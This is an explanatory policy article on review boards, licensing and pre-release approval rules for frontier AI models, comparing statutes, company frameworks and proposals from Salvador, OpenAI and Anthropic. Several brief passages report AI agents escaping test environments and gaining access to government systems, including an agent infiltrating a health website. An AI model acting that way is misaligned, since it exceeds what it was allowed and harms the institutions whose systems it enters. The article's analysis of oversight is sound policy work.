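# Review boards for frontier AI models: who may approve a model, and to whom they answer

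## How frontier AI models are reviewed before release today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Different laws and proposals define the category by the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, or scores on standard tests. The few companies that build these models, most of them in the United States and China, largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for the public.

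Several proposals made since 2023 would move some or all of the decision to train or release a frontier model to a review board. This is a small standing group of named members that examines a model and advises on, certifies or decides its training or release. In the strongest versions, the board would have approval power, meaning that by law or contract a model could not be trained or released without its consent. The board would join an existing system of tests, company policies and a few statutes.

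### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, usually called pre-training, a neural network learns to predict text and other data from a very large set of examples. This takes an enormous amount of computation, which laws measure by the number of arithmetic operations. The company then trains the model further by rewarding the answers and actions it wants, so that the model follows instructions, uses software tools, works through long tasks and refuses certain requests. Staff may then start to use the model in-house, for instance to write code or run experiments. This use, called internal deployment, can go on for months before release, or without any release.

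Release means making the model available outside the company. Usually the company sells access and keeps the model on its own or a partner's servers. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then run and alter the open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

A model can do damage well before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cited recent incidents in which AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. A check done only just before release would come too late for such accidents.

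Reviewers rely mainly on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the model software with a known flaw and record whether it finds and exploits the flaw, or ask it about handling pathogens and have specialists grade the answers. In other evaluations, testers try to get past the model's safeguards by persuading it to answer requests it would normally refuse, or check whether it stays within its instructions when a forbidden shortcut is available. A dangerous result is fairly conclusive, but a reassuring one is less so because a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability might have passed with better tools or a better prompt.

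Companies run most evaluations themselves, and outside groups and government institutes run some. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it focuses on systems likely to match or exceed the best existing ones, and that government evaluators have national security expertise that others lack.

A company's safety framework is a document that connects test results to decisions. It names the capabilities the company considers dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and states which safeguards the company will put in place once a model crosses one. The company writes the framework itself and can change it. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes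 for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Computer Weekly described as voluntary.

### Who decides now

The decision to release a model rests mainly with company executives. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is some evidence, since holding back a finished model is expensive, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged that the model had failed it. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a six-week delay to the next stage of work on his company's latest model.

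Duff Gordon also told MPs that OpenAI could respond to an outside warning by halting the training or deployment of a model it controlled, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported. Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, said that his company would withdraw a model if AISI or one of the British intelligence agencies produced convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing. Both men added that their companies do not always control a model that another firm hosts.

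The committee received evidence that the companies use different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Two government institutes test models before release, both with the developers' agreement. The larger, Britain's AISI, tested more than 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and October 2025, a minister told Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its American counterpart, CAISI, was originally called the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In June 2026 President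 Trump ordered another voluntary scheme, which lets the government examine frontier models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

Neither the law nor developers' goodwill guarantees AISI access to models. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 a parliamentary committee worried that an institute without powers of compulsion might have trouble getting models before release. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. That month AISI said in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka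 Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also conceded that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI also could not block a model if it found something alarming. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights observed in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the institute has no statutory power, and that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

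### What the statutes require

Four statutes in the United States and the European Union deal directly with frontier models, and none of them requires developers to get outside approval before releasing a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, ordinarily within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a large developer's breach of its own framework, which gives the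 frameworks legal force they previously lacked. The company still sets the thresholds in its framework and decides whether a model has crossed them.

The rationale for this design is that legislators know too little to do more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

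How much checking takes place will depend on decisions that California has yet to settle, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports that reach them. Ziosi and her co-authors regard the law as a first step and want California to build up the field of people able to assess models independently. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow its deployment, which is a good deal more than SB 53 provides. (One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers OpenAI.)

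New York and Illinois have followed California's example. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a survey of the American rules by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An annual audit can expose a company that ignored its obligations, but perhaps months after the model went on sale. Tam also describes bipartisan bills in Congress that would require evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems, though none has passed.

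The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, which is the strongest power over a model's availability in any of the four statutes. But a developer that has met its duties may put a model on the European market without the Commission's prior approval.

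### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments over statutes. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no legal force and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator then checks it independently. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure the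 company fixes any problems.

Companies already use this arrangement for their finances, and its merit is that it moves safety problems from the technical department to people whose job is to oversee management. But the company picks and pays the auditor, and the Accord contains no qualifications for the auditor, no test of independence and no duty to publish the results. The National Law Review adds that the text does not prescribe what directors must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, so a committee could read an alarming audit and still allow the release.

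Officials met the signatory companies again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By then they are also to announce a process for internal controls that keep models from reaching digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its committee of directors meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, at least for people with access to the companies' internal workings, but do not give the auditors any authority over a release.

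### Plans for a power to stop

Elsewhere, several governments and legislatures are considering compulsory rules. California has gone furthest in preparing for outside auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. In November his administration, working with four outside experts, recommended further laws. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch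 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The recommendations also include an emergency shutdown power, which would let state officials order a developer to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. California has no such power today, and the legislature would have to create it. Unlike an approval requirement, the power would let a model keep running unless officials had strong evidence to act.

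Australia announced its own plan on 10 November, the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Frontier developers that want to operate in the country would have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. There is no draft law yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists open questions, including which companies the law would cover and what independent evaluation would involve. The announced duties would give evaluators access to a model but would not require anyone to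 approve it afterwards.

The proposals in the British committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, come closer to control over release. The MPs found ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the absence of safety evidence before release and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. They recommend an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims in assessments that independent evaluators examine before deployment. A material change in capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

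The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said ministers should set the level of acceptable risk, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British ban could keep a service out of the UK market but could not stop the company from training the model or releasing it elsewhere. The government has not adopted the plan. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement 10 Downing Street published at the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

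Today, outsiders may test a model, audit its developer or, in the EU, order its withdrawal, but the developer's executives decide whether to release it. The British MPs would let a regulator overrule those executives within limits set by ministers. Another option would be to give a small panel of experts the final say.

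## What it means to require approval in advance

Several arrangements resemble approval power because experts examine a model before release, but the release does not require their consent. The difference appears only when the experts object or have not finished their review.

An adviser gives an opinion that the developer may ignore. A notification rule, such as the one in the EU AI Act, requires the developer to tell an authority about a model but not to wait for an answer. Under mandatory testing, the developer must submit the model for evaluation but decides what to do about the results. A certifier declares that a model meets a standard, but the certificate amounts to approval only where a law or contract forbids release without it. An authority with recall power can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

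The power to recall a model comes closest to the power to approve one. *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador's detailed plan for licensing frontier models in the United States, calls a regulator with recall powers an approval regulator "in all but name", since it would in effect control the decision to launch as well. A company that fears a recall does have good reason to consult the regulator first, but Salvador overstates the similarity. The regulator still has to notice the danger, collect evidence and defend its order while people are using the model. Under an approval rule, the company has to do that work before it can release the model.

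Government approval can also matter when no formal rule requires it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and ruled out interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. Yet that same month his officials limited who could use Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and at their request OpenAI put off the general release of GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. No statute specified the grounds on which the government could refuse approval, the deadline for its answer, or where the companies could appeal.

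### The parts of an approval rule

A legislature that writes an approval rule has to choose which models it covers, when the developer must stop and ask for approval, who has to prove what, what happens if the reviewer is late, and on what grounds the reviewer may refuse.

Most proposals pick out models by the computation used in training, because a developer can state the figure in advance and an authority can check it. Salvador would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Any fixed figure becomes outdated as smaller models improve. Salvador notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters but did worse on a standard test than a late-2023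 model with 7 billion. Anthropic therefore suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities, and Salvador would let the regulator call in unusual models just below his threshold.

The developer might have to seek approval before training, before internal deployment or before release. An early decision can prevent accidents and theft during development, but the reviewer has no finished model to examine. Just before release, the reviewer has better evidence, but the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

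The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with AI evaluations. An unclear result means refusal if the developer must show that a model is safe, but release if the authority must show that it is dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how people draw opposite lessons from uncertainty. It cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI, and that governments should not act on speculative figures. A supporter of approval could agree that the data do not exist and conclude that the developer should therefore carry the burden.

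A default rule determines whether a model may proceed or must wait if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. As the worked example below shows, this rule can matter as much as the formal power to refuse.

The grounds for refusing a model range from narrow to very broad. Anthropic's framework concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Salvador would also have the regulator consider bias and misinformation. A broad list covers more of the harm models do, but it also gives an official who dislikes a company or its model's political answers more ways to justify a refusal.

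### The drug analogy and its critics

Licensing entered the debate about frontier models in 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from companies, universities and research institutes published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. The options for enforcement included a licensing requirement and a supervisory authority with the power to penalise violations.

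The idea had industry support in 2023. Salvador records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that year that his company favoured licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put licensing into a bipartisan plan that September, but Congress did not enact it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most interventionist state proposals had won little support, while those close to existing industry practice had become law.

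The usual precedent for such a licence is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The experiments give officials evidence for their decision, and the licence requirement prevents companies from ignoring the results.

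Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval in advance suits frontier AI, at least in a simple form. Drug regulators can estimate a well-defined risk, such as heart damage, from trials that can enrol thousands of patients and from a century of recorded harm. Models have no comparable record. Regulators may also fall into what the two call the Lucretius problem, assuming that the worst harm they have seen is the worst they will ever face. An applicant might report false results, and officials with little experience of the technology could find them hard to spot. The product is also difficult to define, because a medicine keeps its composition after approval, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.

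A pharmaceutical company needs a steady supply of new approvals, so it has a strong incentive to behave well with the regulator. Salvador argues that AI companies would have the same incentive because each model loses its lead within about a year. The argument is plausible for routine dealings but weaker in the case that worries people most, where a company believes that one exceptionally valuable model is worth a conflict with the regulator.

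### Salvador's two approvals

Salvador responds to these doubts by borrowing mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical federal agency would oversee every model above the computing threshold. For each major project, it would set up a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials, who would decide at each stage whether the developer could continue.

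The developer would need one approval before training. Its application would describe the model, the training data, the security of the data centres and the safety measures in force during the run. It would also include forecasts of the model's test scores at several points in training, with margins of error and reasons. During training, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model, test them and compare the results with the forecasts. If the model did much better than expected, the board could demand tighter security or halt the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is likely to improve much more.

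While the model trained, the agency and the developer would draw up the requirements for release and agree on an experiment to check each one. The FAA's requirements are very specific. For instance, an aircraft's emergency lights need a power supply that lasts at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments, and the agency, with full access to the model, would repeat a sample of them without revealing in advance which ones.

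The board would then decide whether the model could be released. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could offer more evidence, alter the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it in a more restricted way. If the board approved the model, the developer would receive a certificate stating the conditions of deployment, and deploying the model outside those conditions would be illegal. Inspections would continue afterwards, and the agency could suspend or revoke the certificate.

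The list of requirements is the weak point. Aviation regulators learned what to require over decades of flights and accidents, but nobody has yet written a set of requirements that would together establish that a frontier model is safe. Salvador ranks this among the problems that could defeat the scheme. The suggested remedy is to begin with general principles and make them more exact as regulators gain experience. In the early years, much would therefore depend on the board's judgement.

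Salvador cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 as a sign of how well certification works. That count leaves out two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, that killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. As Salvador acknowledges, Boeing had persuaded the FAA to waive one requirement and had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. AI reviewers would similarly depend on developers for information.

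### Two plans from AI companies

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for a federal law, eight days apart. They differ mainly over the power to refuse.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not block the release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and say how it had responded to them. A statute would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

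OpenAI argues that a young institution should take on duties only as its expertise grows, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". A company would face some pressure if it had to publish an alarming report and then explain its decision to go ahead. But OpenAI also writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, and under its plan each lab would still decide when to release its own models. The company has moved some way from Altman's support for licensing in 2023.

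The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that the requirement would have force only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. With its small budget, CAISI could easily fall behind, and the developer could then legally release an unevaluated model. The institute adds that the evaluation methods OpenAI relies on, including measures of how much AI is speeding up its own development, do not yet exist.

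In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that a qualified third party test them for the four dangers in Anthropic's framework. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The tester might be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei says he earlier supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and premature rules might produce paperwork while missing the real dangers. He concluded that this stage was over when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved very good at finding flaws in software.

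Anthropic's detailed proposal is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but the proposal does not require approval before each model release. It sets out options for letting an agency act if it finds one of four violations: the developer had not completed or published its reports and evaluations, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator lacked time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

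Anthropic also offers ways to restrain the agency. A legislature could require the agency to seek these remedies in court instead of imposing them itself, with temporary orders for imminent catastrophes. It could also let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk. These limits would make arbitrary refusals harder, but they would also prevent the agency from acting on a suspicion that a model was dangerous if the developer had filed its reports properly and a qualified evaluator had found nothing seriously wrong. Amodei's plan therefore gives the government a power to stop releases, which is weaker than a general requirement that developers get its consent.

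### A review unfinished on day 30

Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review. By day 30, the evaluators have finished their cybersecurity tests and found no reason to refuse approval. They have not finished testing whether the model can help with biological weapons, because the specialists who grade the answers started late. The developer has announced a launch for the next morning.

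| Rule | What the developer may do on day 30 | What the reviewer may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Release | Finish the tests and give advice |
| Mandatory evaluation without a veto (OpenAI) | Release without penalty | Finish the tests and recommend safeguards |
| Approval, with consent presumed at the deadline | Release | Nothing, unless it also has a power of recall |
| Approval, with no release before consent (Salvador) | Wait | Continue the review |
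| Action against listed violations (Anthropic) | Release, at the risk of a penalty if the evaluator had too little time | Seek a fine or a ban on further releases |
| Recall (EU AI Act) | Release, if it has met its other duties | Evaluate the model and, if necessary, order its withdrawal |

Two rules in the table give the reviewer a formal veto, but they have opposite effects when the reviewer does not act. If the law presumes consent, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, and a government can weaken the whole system by cutting the reviewer's budget. If the model must wait for approval, the reviewer can stop it by doing nothing, and the developer has no reasoned decision to challenge.

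American drug law has used both a deadline for objections and a requirement of approval. A 1938 statute, passed after a toxic liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could sell it. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. When the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

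Kelsey's method suggests a compromise for AI. A statute could pause the review period while a developer owed the reviewer information, and allow one short extension if the reviewer gave written reasons. In the example above, the reviewer would have to explain why the biological tests were late and when they would end. The developer could ask a court to enforce the new deadline.

### Hard cases

Before a training run, a reviewer has only a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error will fall as they add computation, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly, which Anderljung and his co-authors call the unexpected capabilities problem. Approval at this stage therefore cannot establish that the finished model will be safe, but it can ensure that the developer has protected the weights against theft and will stop to test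 during training. Salvador's scheme also rewards accurate forecasts, since a developer that overestimates a model's abilities must pay for unnecessary safeguards and one that underestimates them may have to pause. Even so, Salvador would accept a system that began with approval before release and added approval before training when theft became a greater concern. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes approval before training.

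Developers often update a model after release, sometimes to fix a security flaw. If every update needed new approval, users would have to live with known flaws while they waited, but if none did, a developer could get a modest model approved and then make it far more capable. Salvador would let a developer make safety repairs after notifying the regulator, and would keep the model in service while evaluators repeated some of the tests. OpenAI wants thresholds that determine when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require a new public report when a model became materially more capable in one of the four areas or was released with materially weaker safeguards. A series of small updates could stay below any such threshold unless the law compared each version with the last one that reviewers had examined. Better software around a model can also make it more capable without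 an update, so Salvador also wants periodic tests after release.

A reviewer gets only one chance to intervene with an open-weight model, which is a reason to set a demanding standard. The tests must also differ from those for a hosted service, because users can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Salvador would therefore have evaluators try whatever methods future users will have, including retraining. A model that failed might still qualify for release as a hosted service. An approval rule would not affect weights that a company publishes in a country without one.

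Internal deployment is the easiest kind to conceal, because a company can put a finished model to work for its own engineers without any public event that would alert a regulator. OpenAI would have certified assessors periodically look at highly capable internal models, and Anthropic would require a risk report every six months that includes internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. Either measure could uncover a dangerous model, though perhaps long after staff had begun to use it. Salvador would count internal use as deployment that needs a certificate, but admits that enforcement would be very hard. One proposed remedy is to protect whistleblowers. In 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told American regulators about the software used to cheat emissions tests in 11 million vehicles.

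### China's filing system

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this filing is a request for approval rather than a notification, because officials examine the service and can send the application back, and the company cannot launch until they accept it.

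The main criteria concern what a model says. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, infringement of commercial and personal rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses. The company must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer.

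The Cyberspace Administration counted 346 services that had completed the process by the end of March 2025. It accepted 238 in 2024 alone, about 20 a month. A state can evidently run a compulsory pre-release check on a large scale while its companies continue to produce competitive models. But officials can mark answers to a list of questions fairly quickly. Finding out whether an agent can break into a well-defended network takes more work, and the Chinese figures are a poor guide to how long such reviews would take. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, including those it deploys only internally.

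### The argument for prior approval

The case for an approval rule rests on five premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause grave harm.
2. Some of that harm would be irreversible.
3. Developers would bear only a small part of the cost, so they have an incentive to take more risk than the public would accept.
4. Remedies after release, such as fines, damages and recall, are too slow or too weak to correct this.
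5. Reviewers can identify dangerous models well enough for the harm they prevent to outweigh the delays and mistaken refusals they cause.

The evidence for the first premise is strongest in cybersecurity. Even Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who firmly opposes prior approval, accepts in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that concerns about models such as Claude Mythos are legitimate. He argues that attackers succeed because important systems run on insecure and outdated software, as they did before advanced AI, so he would repair the systems instead of holding back the models. He is right about the underlying weakness, but repairs take time, and a reviewer could use a short delay to let operators fix the flaws that a new model can find. His remedy also does not extend to biological weapons, since nobody can patch the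 human body against an unknown pathogen.

Some types of release are harder to reverse than others. A developer cannot retrieve published or stolen weights, and a pathogen would keep spreading after the model that helped design it went offline. But a developer can switch off a model it hosts. The second premise therefore supports approval much more strongly for open-weight models than for hosted ones, where a recall power that worked within hours might prevent most of the damage.

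Salvador describes a familiar market failure in which the developer gets most of the reward while the whole population bears the risk. Salvador cites a 2024 report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. Companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company that waits on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a common rule would reduce that risk among the companies it covered.

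Castro answers the fourth premise by arguing that American law already prefers later remedies for products of this kind. He regards AI models as information products, closer to software, publishing or speech than to drugs. The law punishes fraud and defamation after publication and does not make authors ask permission first. The comparison fits a chatbot that writes essays better than an agent that enters a computer system without authority, because the agent causes damage through its actions. Damages are also a limited remedy, since a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. OpenAI wants developers to remain liable for severe harm, but the Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's plan states this as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

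Castro's remaining objections concern delay. He notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop a model in months. Few supporters of approval want anything so slow, and Salvador's scheme would save time by settling the release requirements during training. The institute also estimates that the United States has only about five frontier labs, so the number of applications should be manageable. But even a two-month delay would matter in this market, and Salvador counts the possible loss of American leadership among the most serious problems with licensing.

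The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Castro expects other countries to keep building frontier models, and people in the United States could download any whose weights were public. An American rule would then slow American companies without stopping people from getting the same capability. The reply is that a national rule still covers the developers within its jurisdiction, and that it matters most while those developers are ahead. If foreign open-weight models caught up, much of the benefit would disappear.

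Castro also predicts that approval would become political, with companies competing for official favour. Anthropic proposes safeguards against this, including equal treatment of equally capable models and quick access to a court. In June 2026 the government was able to hold up releases without an approval statute, so a statute with narrow grounds and a deadline might leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. It would not help much if officials ignored its limits or the courts deferred to them.

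The fifth premise is the least secure. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether governments have the technical and institutional means to carry out popular proposals for regulating AI. Licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for judging a model before release, which would take months or years to establish, according to Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could strengthen the largest companies and, at worst, make the public less safe by obstructing useful safety research. They raise many of the same concerns about registration, disclosure and auditing. Poor tests do more damage under licensing, however, because they can lead a reviewer with a veto to block a model that should be released or approve one that should not.

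Guha and colleagues believe that careful design can reduce these problems. A legislature could first apply the veto only to the few dangers for which evaluators have reasonable tests, and extend it as the methods improved. Even then, a panel would sometimes misjudge good evidence. Castro would rather give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with their developers. Supporters of approval should want this too, since a reviewer that cannot evaluate a model has no sound basis for approving it. They disagree with him about who should decide when CAISI finds something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model.

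## Proposed review boards: members, appointment and procedure

A legislature that wants a review board has to decide whether the board can block a model, who chooses its members and how many of them must agree. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) is a useful checklist. It covers boards that AI companies set up to reduce the risks from their own work, but most of its questions apply equally to government or industry-wide boards. The questions fall under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

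### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the company's directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping assess risks, reviewing the company's risk management, interpreting its ethical principles, and taking reports from whistleblowers. One board can do several of these jobs, though they call for different people. Reviewing risk management is close to auditing, and the researchers expect most members of an ethics board to lack the expertise for it.

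For releases, the proposed board would resemble an institutional review board, the kind of committee that approves research on human subjects. It could examine a model itself, check someone else's review for obvious mistakes, or commission an outside review. Any of these can backfire if the company's own teams rely on the board and become less careful, especially if the board has time only for a quick check.

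The legal structure determines how much the board learns and what it can enforce. Members of an internal board are employees who know the company and can get information easily, but management can disband the board whenever it likes. An external board is a separate organisation, or a group of individuals, working under contract. The contract can make the board's decisions binding, and one board can serve several companies and learn from all of them. But a company that ignores the board faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract, which it might accept if its model is very valuable. A statute can go further by making it illegal to release a model without the board's approval.

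Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the board choose later ones, so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction. They say removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that disagreement with the member's decisions should never be enough. This advice fits a company's board better than a public one, since a public board that chose its own later members would have little outside check on its membership.

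Most of the boards the researchers studied had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can handle more cases and include a wider range of people, while a smaller one makes discussion and agreement easier but is more affected by a single conflict of interest. None of the external boards seemed to require full-time work, and one held only two official meetings a year, which would be far too few for reviewing a frontier model in a few weeks. The researchers accept that complex, high-stakes cases need more of the members' time, but expect qualified people who can work full-time to be hard to find.

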